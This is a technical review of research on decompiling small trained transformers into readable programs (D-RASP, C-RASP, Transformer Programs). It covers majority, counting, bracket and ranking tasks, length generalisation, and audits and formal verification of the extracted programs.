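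The program matched the model's answers on 99% of inputs. The comparison rule is less certain than this figure suggests, because Huang and colleagues inferred it from sample inputs to a function that no primitive could replace. Their models for nesting depths of 2 and 12 use more complicated versions of the algorithm, in which attention weights a and b unequally.

### Which models could be decompiled?

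Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models, with learned position codes and one, two or four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task they kept the model that did best on long inputs, and for some tasks they also kept other models for comparison.

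| Type of task | Tasks | Length-generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal language | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks were most-frequent, binary majority, interleaved majority, sorting, reciting numbers, and three kinds of copying in which no token or no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. The models failed to generalise on copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even. Neither the models for these three tasks nor the three language models that failed to generalise could be decompiled.

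The algorithmic results cover 31 models and training checkpoints. Layer normalisation could be made linear in the 13 that scored at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and in none of the others. Model size mattered much less than whether the model generalised.

### Do short programs predict length generalisation?

This pattern is relevant to Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about short RASP programs. The conjecture sets three conditions for length generalisation: a single transformer can solve the task at every length; a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP, describes that solution; and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. RASP-L mainly limits arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot, for example, halve a position to find the middle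 of the input.

They tested the conjecture by changing the format of difficult tasks. Ordinary addition did not generalise. They then labelled the digits and had the model write its answer from the last digit to the first, which makes the program much shorter. Most models trained this way on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries. With the digits in normal order, models failed on such chains until the training data included more long chains. The conjecture had predicted both effects.

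*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* turned the idea into a theorem, using a language called C-RASP whose variables are counts and true-or-false values. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. The bracket rules above take four lines:

```
A(i) := # [j ≤ i] Qa(j)
B(i) := # [j ≤ i] Qb(j)
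may_open(i) := A(i) − B(i) ≤ 3
may_close(i) := B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)
```

Here Qa(j) is true if position j holds an a, so A(i) is the number of a's up to position i.

The theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, the learner considers every transformer that is correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens and picks one of the simplest. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. If a C-RASP program solves the task, from some n onwards the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. Because the program exists, the complexity of the chosen transformers is bounded, so they can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so longer training inputs eventually rule it out.

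Real training doesn't search for the simplest solution or see every short input. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, or prove that models fail on tasks outside C-RASP. In experiments on the same 17 languages, however, transformers generalised on the 13 for which the researchers found C-RASP programs. The researchers proved that no such program exists for the other four.

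*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying this type of transformer, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for an extension called `C*-RASP`. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise) has a C-RASP program, and proves that all such languages can be built from bracket languages of limited depth. In experiments with 125 regular languages, models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols stayed almost perfectly accurate at up to 500 if the language was in C-RASP, and soon failed if it wasn't. These results come from the best run for each language, so they indicate what models can learn more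 than what they usually learn.

The evidence above concerns behaviour, but decompilation provides the most direct evidence so far that many trained models also contain something like the short programs. Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted form of D-RASP can compute exactly what C-RASP can. Programs in this form round their results to a fixed precision, don't use positions, and have only logarithms of positive fractions (or minus infinity) in their `select` and `project` matrices. Softmax turns those logarithms back into fractions, so comparing two attention averages amounts to comparing counts multiplied by whole numbers.

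Program length is a weaker measure of simplicity in D-RASP than in RASP-L. Huang and colleagues count lines, but one line can hold a matrix with more than 20,000 entries or a feed-forward function of any complexity. The central step of their five-line sorting program is a learned table with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. The table has a clear pattern, with each number attending mostly to slightly larger ones, but the line count doesn't measure how simple that pattern is.

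### What does a failed decompilation mean?

Five of the language models that generalised could not be decompiled, even though each scored 100% at every tested length. In all five, replacing the division in layer normalisation with a constant changed too many answers. The five languages were:

- binary strings without three 0s in a row
- strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four
- repetitions of abab
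- brackets nested at most three deep
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0

The depth-3 bracket model is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that generalising models contain short programs. Decompilation failed for this model but worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12, even though a C-RASP program for depth 3 differs from the one above by a single number. The model may have learned a different solution that depends on normalisation, or the usual one in a form that the method can't extract, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

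The last language on the list has no C-RASP program, so the theory predicts that decompilation will fail and that models will generalise poorly. The earlier experiments did find poor generalisation, but Huang and colleagues' model scored 100%. They suggest this is because they did not design especially difficult test strings for the language.

They argue that one shouldn't expect to decompile models that fail to generalise, because such models probably rely on heuristics that no short program can express. On this view, a failed decompilation is evidence about the model, not a fault in the method. They accept that the method can also miss an existing program, for example when normalisation isn't close to linear or a feed-forward layer can't be split.

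A follow-up experiment by Huang and colleagues only partly supports this reading. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and beyond 50 tokens a model that doesn't generalise may give erratic answers that are hard for any short program to reproduce. They therefore took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and repeated the first pruning round using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the models now passed, but in the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once normalisation was linear. So some models that fail on long inputs have a compact mechanism for short ones, although a program extracted from short inputs can't explain why the model fails on longer ones.

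The link between generalisation and decompilation also loosened when the researchers trained ten models from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. The number of models that generalised equalled the number they could decompile in five tasks but not in the other three:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved majority | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
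| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Models that solved the same task often gave similar programs, but not always identical ones. The seven decompiled models for copying without repeated pairs had seven different pruned graphs and four different programs. Two models can share a program even if their graphs differ, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step.

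## How do trained transformers find the majority or most frequent token?

The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for the most-frequent task has three lines, none of which produces a count. The task is to find the most common letter in a string of letters from a to z. The string comes between a BOS token and a separator token (SEP), and the model has to answer right after SEP.

An attention head that gives every token equal weight outputs each token's share of the input. With n letters plus BOS and SEP, a letter that occurs c times has a share of c/(n + 2). If the model multiplies every share by the same constant k and uses the results as logits, two letters x and y differ by:

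logit(x) − logit(y) = k · (c(x) − c(y)) / (n + 2)

The denominator changes the size of this difference but not its sign. The letter with the highest count therefore gets the highest logit at any length, and the model doesn't need to represent n.

For example, on the string o b r o, the head averages six tokens at SEP. The extracted program uses k = 10,000 and gives BOS and SEP a logit of zero.

| Token | Count | Share | Logit |
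|---|---|---|---|
| o | 2 | 2/6 | 3,333 |
| b | 1 | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| r | 1 | 1/6 | 1,667 |
| BOS | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| SEP | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Any other letter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is o. Writing the string twice changes the three letters' shares to 4/10, 2/10 and 2/10, and o still wins.

### The three-line program

| Line | Code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | Averages the tokens so far with equal weights |
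| 2 | `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))` | Turns each letter's share into that letter's logit |
| 3 | `prediction = softmax(logits1)` | Turns the logits into probabilities |

The empty brackets in line 1 mean that no selector influences the attention. The entries of `a1` are shares that add up to one, although co-author Aleksandra Bakalova (2026) describes them as counts in a plain-language summary of the work.

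The heat map for line 2 has a row for each input token and a column for each possible answer. The letters form a diagonal line, so the share of o affects only the logit of o, and every letter has the same multiplier. The rows for special tokens are zero. If special tokens followed the same diagonal, a string with one letter would produce a three-way tie, because BOS, the letter and SEP would each have a share of 1/3.

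The model outputs the answer with the highest logit, as it does on every task. This last step selects the token with the largest share, so no line of the program searches for it.

The full translation of a one-layer, one-head model has 13 lines, and only three of them correspond to lines in this program. Pruning removed all four selectors, so neither the current token nor any position affects the attention weights. It removed everything that used positions, so the order of the letters doesn't matter. It also removed the feed-forward layer, so no step compares one letter's share with another's. The direct route from the current token to the logits couldn't help, because the current token is always SEP when the model has to answer.

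Huang and colleagues extracted the same three-line program from a one-layer model and a four-layer model, each with four heads per layer. The full translations of these models have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, two to three times the maximum training length, the one-layer model scores 98.4% and the four-layer model scores 99.7%.

The same method is enough for binary majority. For 0 1 1 0 1 with BOS and SEP, the shares are 2/7 for 0 and 3/7 for 1, so the answer is 1. The program for this task has the same structure, but it comes from a much smaller model. That model has one layer, one head and 16 entries in its residual stream instead of 256, and it scored 100% at every tested length.

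### The same program from different training runs

Huang and colleagues trained the one-layer most-frequent model ten times from different random starting points. All ten models generalised to long inputs and could be decompiled. Pruning left seven different connection graphs, but all seven gave the same program. Pruning the ten binary majority models left six different graphs, which also gave a single program.

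Part of the explanation is that a program doesn't record which head does the averaging. The binary majority models have only one head, so in their case the later simplification must have removed the differences, for example by replacing a feed-forward function with an operation that leaves its input unchanged.

Agreement between runs is good evidence that training reliably finds this algorithm, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network. The pruning test shows that one average and a read-out are enough to reproduce the model's answers when constants replace the other signals. But the other heads in a four-head model might hold the same average. Zsámboki and colleagues found such duplication in their 16-head majority model.

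### Where the program and the model differ

The program is slightly more accurate than the one-layer model it came from. With the learned read-out matrix replaced by the exact diagonal one, the program's accuracy rounds to 100%, and it matches the model on 99% of inputs. The program therefore explains how the model gets answers right, but it can't explain most of the model's mistakes because it doesn't make them. For the four-layer model, both figures round to 100%.

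Near-ties are a likely source of such mistakes. The program gives all tokens equal weight, while a trained head may be slightly uneven. Suppose a binary string has 75 1s and 74 0s, and the head gives each 0 just 2% more weight than each 1. The 0s then count as about 75.5 and outweigh the 1s. The same head would get a string with three 1s and two 0s right. A one-token lead is a smaller fraction of a longer string, and the program's three lines don't show how small a lead the model can detect.

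The program does not break ties. In a a b b, both letters have a share of 2/6 and get equal logits. A trained model would still output one of them, presumably because of small irregularities in its weights.

The program also doesn't show how confident the model is. The factor of 10,000 comes from the library of primitives, which applies it to all such matrices to make the output nearly all-or-nothing. In a 150-letter string, a letter that appears once more than the next most frequent one gets a logit about 66 higher, so the program gives it practically all the probability. The model's own probabilities may be much less extreme, but match accuracy doesn't measure this difference because it compares only the top answers.

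### How attention becomes equal, and whether it has to be

Softmax gives equal weights when all the attention scores are equal. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes one way a model can make the scores equal. The model in the study was a one-layer, one-head encoder with only eight entries per vector, trained to output the most common token at every position. For a a b b b c c, the correct output is seven b's.

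Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each vector, so the entries of every key sum to zero. If all the entries of a query are equal, its dot product with any such key is zero. For example, the query (2, 2, 2) scores zero with both (3, −1, −2) and (1, 1, −2). Every key therefore gets the same attention weight. The trained model learned queries that pointed in this direction.

That finding describes the queries but doesn't test whether the answer depends on equal attention. Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they pruned their models for the most-frequent task. With all the selectors removed, the attention weights became exactly equal, and the answers hardly changed. Their method replaces only the division in layer normalisation and keeps the subtraction of the mean, so their models could use the queries in the same way.

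Equal attention is the simplest solution, but a model can use any fixed, positive weights as long as its read-out compensates for them. Suppose a head gives each 0 twice the weight of each 1, and a string has four 0s and five 1s. The 0s get 8 units of weight and the 1s get 5. If the read-out halves the contribution of the 0s, the comparison becomes 4 against 5, and the model correctly picks 1.

This fits an experiment by Zsámboki and colleagues. They edited their majority model's attention weights and found that uneven weights did little harm over a wide range. They fitted a new boundary to each head's output, and moving the boundary makes the same correction as rescaling the read-out.

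### Three majorities at once

A single average over the whole input no longer works if the input contains several strings, each with its own majority. In the interleaved majority task, the model receives three binary strings of equal length. The input lists the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on. After SEP, the model must output the three majorities in order and then an end token. Attention therefore has to pick out one string at a time.

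Huang and colleagues extracted a seven-line program for this task from a model with four layers and one attention head per layer. The program uses only the first layer.

| Line | Code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=a)` | Scores tokens by symbol; at SEP, directs attention to the bits |
| 2 | `s2 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k%3==q%3==0))` | Selects every third position |
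| 3 | `a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2, v=token)` | Averages the selected tokens |
| 4 | `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | Compares the shares of 0, 1 and SEP |
| 5 | `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | Uses the results directly as logits |
| 6 | `logits2 = project(op=c)` | Adds a constant in favour of the end token |
| 7 | `prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)` | Turns the logits into probabilities |

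The heat map for line 2 repeats every three positions. Read literally, the condition in the code covers only positions divisible by three, but the program works as the researchers describe it if two positions match whenever they are a multiple of three apart. The random offsets that training adds to the positions then don't affect which ones match, because they shift every position equally.

For example, the strings 1 1 0, 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 interleave to form 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1. BOS is at position 0, the bits are at positions 1 to 9, and SEP is at position 10.

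| Current position | Token there | Positions with the same remainder | Bits from the input | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SEP | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | 1 1 0 | End |

Each new output moves the current position along by one, so attention moves to the next string without the model having to track how many answers it has given. After the third answer, the matching positions are those of the first string again. The current token is now a bit, so line 1 no longer steers attention away from SEP, and SEP's presence in the average signals that the output is complete.

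No primitive could replace the feed-forward function in line 4, so readers have to infer what it does from sample inputs. In all 32 samples for the answer 1, the logit is positive if 1s have a larger share than 0s and negative if they have a smaller share. It is 28.4 when the shares are 90% and 1%, but only 2.8 when they are 53% and 46%. The logit for the end token is positive in every sample where SEP has a share of at least 12%, and negative in every sample where SEP is absent.

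If line 1 weighted all matching tokens equally, SEP's share would fall far below 12% in long inputs. With 50 bits in each string, for example, SEP would be one of 52 matching tokens after the third answer, a share of about 2%. Its share is as high as 72% in some samples, so line 1 must give SEP much more weight than it gives each bit.

The code also implies a flaw, because the current position always matches itself. The second average therefore includes the first answer, and the third includes the second answer. Neither selector can distinguish an answer from an input bit, because line 1 depends only on the symbols and line 2 only on the remainders. If the second string were 0 1 0, the first answer would add a 1 to its two 0s and one 1, producing a tie. The learned scores in line 1 could partly offset this by giving less weight to bits that equal the current one. The program matched the model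 on 97% of inputs.

### The case where models failed to generalise but yielded programs

Interleaved majority is much more sensitive to the training set-up than the single contests. The three models Huang and colleagues kept for this task were all perfect on the training lengths but differed greatly on longer inputs.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Entries in the residual stream | Accuracy at 51–100 tokens | Accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Decompiled |
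|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 99.6% | 91.7% | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 74.0% | 19.5% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 98.5% | 97.9% | Yes |

The model in the first row barely passed the researchers' 90% threshold for length generalisation. When they trained ten models with the same settings but different starting points, none passed it. Two of the ten could still be decompiled, and each gave a different program.

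This does not necessarily contradict the idea that only models that generalise contain short programs, because the two thresholds measure different things. Generalisation requires the model to be 90% accurate on the longest inputs alone, while decompilation requires a program to agree with the model on 90% of all inputs of up to 150 tokens. A model that is always right up to 100 tokens and right 80% of the time beyond that would fail the first test. But if input lengths are spread evenly, a program that always gives the correct answer would agree with that model on about 93% of inputs and pass the second.

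The two decompiled models may have been near misses of this kind, though we can't confirm this from the number of models that passed each test. If so, the programs describe how these models usually work but don't explain why they fail on long inputs. The program for the first-row model is a poor description either way, because its match accuracy fell to 80% once primitives replaced the learned operations.

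### Comparing two counts with a threshold

The four-line program described above, for brackets nested at most four deep, extends the same idea. Binary majority only requires checking whether one count exceeds another. The bracket program also checks that the opening brackets (a) so far outnumber the closing brackets (b) by fewer than four before it allows another a. Shares are again sufficient, because BOS's share serves as the unit for this threshold. The model scored 98.3% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

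The thresholds alone don't explain why this program needs a feed-forward function when the majority program does not. A valid string never has more closing than opening brackets at any point, so the model could allow the end of the string whenever 0.5 · #BOS − (#a − #b) is positive, where # is the number of times a token has occurred. A read-out matrix can compute the sign of this expression directly from the shares. Similar formulas exist for the rules that allow another a or b. The extracted program describes the solution that training found, which may not be the shortest.

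The program for depth 2 has nine lines and gives a and b unequal attention, so its average contains weighted shares of the two tokens. It combines a feed-forward function, the current token and a constant in favour of a to produce the right answers. The program was perfect on inputs of up to 150 tokens. But Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on brackets by Wen and colleagues, which suggests that such unbalanced attention may eventually cause errors on much longer strings.

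The depth-12 program has 14 lines and uses two heads. The first head averages all tokens equally, and its feed-forward function roughly checks whether the brackets balance. This function makes mistakes, such as lowering the logit for another opening bracket when only one has appeared, although eleven more could follow. The second head gives extra weight to BOS, and a separate function of its output raises that logit by more than the first function lowered it.

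That second function also favours ending the string when BOS has a small share, which happens in long inputs. Whether a bracket string may end doesn't depend on its length, so this may be another correction for errors elsewhere in the model. The complete program still agreed with the model on 99% of inputs.

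## Do transformers built to be readable yield correct counting programs?

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from ordinary transformers only approximate the models. Friedman and colleagues instead restrict the transformer, before training it, to components that translate directly into Python, so the resulting code computes exactly what the trained network computes. They call these networks Transformer Programs.

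### How a Transformer Program works

In the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, different pieces of information can overlap. A Transformer Program keeps them apart. Its residual stream is a list of named variables, each with its own entries, and every new component appends a variable to the list. For algorithmic tasks, the list starts with the token, the position and a constant called `ones`, which is 1 everywhere. The network is then built from these parts:

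- **Categorical attention** copies a value from one position to another. Each head has a rule that pairs every query value with exactly one key value, such as "if this token is a, look for b". The head copies from the nearest position that fits, or from BOS if none does.
- **Numerical attention** uses the same kind of rule but adds up a number over all matching positions.
- **Feed-forward layers** are lookup tables. Each one reads two variables and returns a value for every combination.
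- **The classifier** has a weight for each variable and each possible answer. It adds up the contributions and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Numerical attention has counting built in. For the histogram task, the head only has to learn a rule that pairs each symbol with itself. In simplified form, the code is:

```
pattern = select(tokens, tokens, same_symbol)
count = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
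```

In the sequence 0 1 1 0 1, each 1 matches three positions, so the head adds three ones and returns 3, whereas ordinary attention would average them and return 1. A Transformer Program therefore doesn't need to read a count from the attention weight on BOS.

Training is harder than in an ordinary transformer because a choice between rules or variables has no useful gradient. Friedman and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each choice with a weighted mixture of the options. It gives each option a learned score, adds random noise, divides by a temperature and applies softmax. Without the noise, two options that score 1 and 0 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, while at 0.01 the first gets practically all the weight. They lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 epochs, then keep only the best option for each choice and print the result as Python. The classifier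 keeps its real-valued weights, so the code comes with a table of numbers.

### The original results

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues tested the method on small versions of seven tasks. For the counting tasks, the maximum length and the vocabulary size were both eight. These tasks included the histogram task, frequency ranking and the "double histogram", in which the model reports how many different tokens occur as often as the current one. For the input "a b b c", the answer is "2 1 1 2", because a and c both occur once and only b occurs twice. The scores below are the share of individual output tokens that were correct.

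| Task | With numerical attention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 83.20% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 55.89% |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69% | 64.13% |

The right-hand column comes from networks in which no component could read a numerical variable. The fall from 100% to 83% suggests that the histogram result depends heavily on the built-in adding. Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks except the histogram tasks, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that the built-in adding explains these exceptions too.

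The researchers attribute the weaker results mainly to training. They tested this on string reversal with a length and vocabulary of 16, a task that a short program solves perfectly. Networks trained from random starting points reached only 23–24% accuracy. When the researchers set the attention rules by hand and trained only the feed-forward layer, accuracy rose to 94–95%, so the main difficulty was evidently finding the right attention rules.

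In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues searched a wider range of network sizes. Accuracy on the histogram task reached 100% even at the smallest size, with one layer, two heads and two feed-forward modules. It stayed about the same on inputs up to ten tokens longer than any in training. The students had hoped to confirm from the code that the networks had learned the underlying algorithms, but they found the code too hard to follow.

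### Right tokens and right answers

Lee and colleagues audited the method using the wider range of sizes. They covered nine tasks, the original seven plus two versions of addition that the students had introduced. For each task they trained 48 network designs from five random starting points, for a total of 2,160 models. They then measured how often the best models got a whole answer right, because a single wrong entry makes a ranking wrong.

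| Task | Whole answers correct | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Brackets, one type | 98.60% | 99.89% |
| Double histogram | 97.45% | 98.41% |
| Brackets, two types | 95.75% | 99.35% |
| Addition with digit labels | 39.66% | 91.52% |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45% | 82.89% |
| Addition | 2.73% | 75.12% |

If each of seven entries were right 82.89% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right 27% of the time. The ranking model's whole answers were right less often than that. Both of its scores also include the filler symbols that pad a short ranking to the length of the input, so they partly measure whether the model correctly predicts where the ranking ends.

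The table shows only the best models. Across five starting points, the share of correct double histograms ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%, and the share of correct rankings from 6.7% to 19.1%. Lee and colleagues selected the ranking model by token accuracy, so the one in the table doesn't have the highest share of fully correct answers.

### A count without a label

One histogram model with a perfect test score answers "six" when the input is seven copies of 4, because its code reads the possible answers from the column headings of the classifier's weight table, which stop at 6.

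Inputs contain one to seven tokens from an alphabet of six. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs repeat one token seven times, so a random training set of about 16,000 inputs will usually contain none of them.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on every possible input. It got 42 wrong:

| Highest count in the input | Inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
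| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

The missing label can explain the last row but not the 36 errors above it, because "six" was an available answer. Examples with a count of six are also rare, so the classifier probably had too few to learn good weights.

The 42 errors amount to about one input in 8,000. A test set of 2,000 inputs, drawn uniformly at random from all possible inputs, would miss all of them 78% of the time. A perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct, even on the lengths and symbols it was trained on.

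### Repairing the histogram model

Lee and colleagues repaired the model by changing the training data and retraining the whole network. They built 45% of the examples to have high counts. Most of these repeated a single token throughout, and in the rest one token filled at least half the positions. This added the label "seven" and gave the model many more examples of six. Five models trained from different starting points then got all 335,922 inputs right.

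The five networks are therefore correct on inputs of up to seven tokens from this alphabet. The check ran the networks after their choices had become discrete, rather than the printed Python code, but the conversion is designed to preserve every answer. The check doesn't cover longer inputs, and an input with eight equal tokens would again need a label the classifier lacks.

The researchers also traced how one repaired program answers seven copies of 4. Its first counting head returns 7 at every position. A later head adds up these counts over the matching positions, which gives 7 × 7 = 49. The classifier uses both numbers:

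| Source of the score | Label "six" | Label "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| First count (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The direct count favours the wrong label, but the sum of counts outweighs it. Someone who read only the first counting head would see a correct histogram algorithm, but not how the program chooses between six and seven.

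The same approach failed for sorting. The original sorting models made an average of 11 errors on the 19,530 possible inputs, some of them on inputs whose tokens were all the same. Adding the same share of high-count examples fixed the inputs with six identical tokens but raised the average to 48, apparently because the repeated examples displaced more varied ones. Of about 30 models trained with different mixtures, only one sorted every input correctly.

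### A correct count that leads to a wrong ranking

In frequency ranking, a program can count correctly and still give the wrong answer. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct ranking is 4 3 1, since 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The original program answers 4 4 1. After Lee and colleagues changed the training data, a new program answered 4 1 1. Both programs get the second entry wrong, and in each case a correct count is the deciding factor.

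| Program | Source of the score | Correct answer, 3 | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 (for 4) |
| Original | Number of 4s (4) | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Original | Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |
| Retrained | Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 (for 1) |
| Retrained | Number of 3s (2) | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Retrained | Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In the original program, one head counts the 4s and passes the result to both the first and second output positions. The classifier has the same weights at every position, so this count favours 4 over 3 by about 7.1 points at both. That helps at the first position, where 4 is the right answer. At the second, the rest of the program would have to favour 3 by more than 7.1 points to make up for it, and it does so by only 0.1.

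The retrained program has a different rule. At each position where the input token is a 3, the head counts the 3s. The second input token is a 3, so the head correctly returns 2 there. The classifier then lowers the score of 3 by four points for each 3 in the input, so 1 gets the highest score instead, less than 0.005 above the score of a repeated 4.

These sums explain the last step of the decision, but they are not an ablation. The count may also feed into later lookup tables, so removing it could change the "everything else" row too.

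Lee and colleagues noticed that many errors involved ties, so they trained a new network and aimed for 40% of its training examples to have at least three tokens tied for the highest count. The share of correct rankings rose from 16.45% to 57.60%. But they also used about five times as much data and a slightly larger network, and they tested it on inputs with more ties, so the improvement can't be credited to the tied examples alone. The 57.60% was also measured on the network before its choices became fully discrete, while the ranking errors above come from the Python code.

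More data alone didn't help. In a separate comparison of smaller networks, raising the requested number of ordinary examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.8% to 69.2%.

Each of the two ranking programs has 96 attention heads and feed-forward modules and more than 2,000 lines of code. The researchers can trace how the code produces any single answer, but they did not recover the overall ranking algorithm from either program.

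Lee and colleagues wrote a correct two-layer ranking program for inputs of limited size. It counts each symbol, finds where that symbol first occurs and looks up the answer in a table. The table has to handle ties because an attention rule can check whether two values are equal but can't directly check whether one position comes before another. The drawback is the table's size, which grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V the number of symbols. For seven tokens and six symbols, the table already has about 118,000 entries.

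### Accuracy lost on the way to discrete code

Lowering the temperature can damage a good network. While choices are still mixtures, a later component may come to rely on a blend of two variables, which disappears when the choice is reduced to one variable. In the audit, one addition network got 90.50% of whole answers right at epoch 71, but the Python program extracted then got 14.16% right. Training the network to the end gave 56.12%.

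A network's score during training is a poor guide to the program it finally yields, and the double histogram is the clearest counting example. When the training data included more high counts, all five networks scored above 99.89% at some point during training, but their final scores were 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

### Checking programs with a constraint solver

Running a program on every input works only for small domains. The audit also used a constraint solver, which takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. To check a histogram program on seven tokens, the conditions are:

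1. Each of the seven unknown tokens is one of the six symbols.
2. The internal values and outputs follow from the tokens by the program's rules and weights.
3. At least one output differs from the true count.

Any solution the solver finds is an input that the program gets wrong. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the program is correct at that length, provided the conditions describe the program and the task accurately. If it times out, we don't know whether the program is correct at that length. Lee and colleagues ran every suspected error through the Python code before accepting it.

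The task description can also be too weak to rule out every wrong program. For frequency ranking, the conditions required every distinct token to appear, with counts that never increase from one entry to the next, but they did not require the right order among ties. A violation was a real error, but a program could order ties wrongly and still meet the conditions.

Proving a program correct took much longer as inputs grew. For the best double histogram program, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs of six tokens, and for seven tokens it hadn't finished after eight hours. Running the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length was more practical and showed no errors. Finding an error can be easier than proving there is none, and the checks found a wrong answer among the roughly one billion strings of 15 brackets of two types.

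The checks found no errors in the histogram, double histogram and sorting models, three of the nine that the researchers selected after changing the training. The other six had errors. The reversal model, for example, got 99.79% of sampled answers right but reversed 3 1 3 to 3 3 3.

A proof that covers all input lengths requires a different kind of program. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check programs written in C-RASP, the counting language used in the theorem about length generalisation. Their title uses "transformer programs" more broadly than Friedman and colleagues do. Jiang, Hague and colleagues turn each count into a running total that changes by 0 or 1 at each token, then pass the result to software that engineers use to check control systems.

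Two majority programs illustrate why running totals help. One keeps separate counts of the a's and b's, A and B, and checks whether A > B. The other keeps only the difference, D, and checks whether D > 0. At the start, D = A − B. Each a raises both sides by one and each b lowers both by one, so the equation holds after any number of tokens. The two programs therefore agree on every input, and proving this doesn't require checking inputs one by one.

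Such a proof isn't always available, because no procedure can decide every question about C-RASP programs. The proof also applies only to the program, not to a trained network. Jiang and colleagues can search for a C-RASP program that fits a set of examples, and the search and checks together took at most 300 seconds for each test problem. However, they have no practical way to translate an ordinary trained transformer into C-RASP.

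### Later designs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) is one of two later designs meant to make readable transformers more capable. It changes the training method so that choices become discrete more smoothly, lets attention heads blend one-to-one rules with graded scores, and adds position information to the numbers that numerical attention sums.

| Task | Transformer Programs, retrained for comparison | Adaptive version |
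|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| Double histogram | 66.78% | 91.81% |
| Frequency ranking | 76.44% | 80.80% |

The ranking program also shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. The large gain on the double histogram is less impressive because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original design. Lai-Dang and colleagues used 10,000 training examples instead of 16,000, which may partly explain their low baseline. These figures also measure accuracy on single tokens, which the audit found can be high even when very few rankings are correct.

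In Lee and colleagues' own implementation, the adaptive method averaged 65.0% token accuracy on frequency ranking, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary method. Differences between the implementations might explain this, but the benefit is at least not robust. The position information also makes the model harder to read, because a head that adds up position values along with `ones` returns a number that depends on where the matches are, not just a count.

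*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable in the residual stream is a single number. Attention only copies a number from one position to another, and small feed-forward modules do all the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. After training, software searches for a short formula that reproduces each module. For the task of adding the last two inputs, the result simplifies to the current input plus the previous one.

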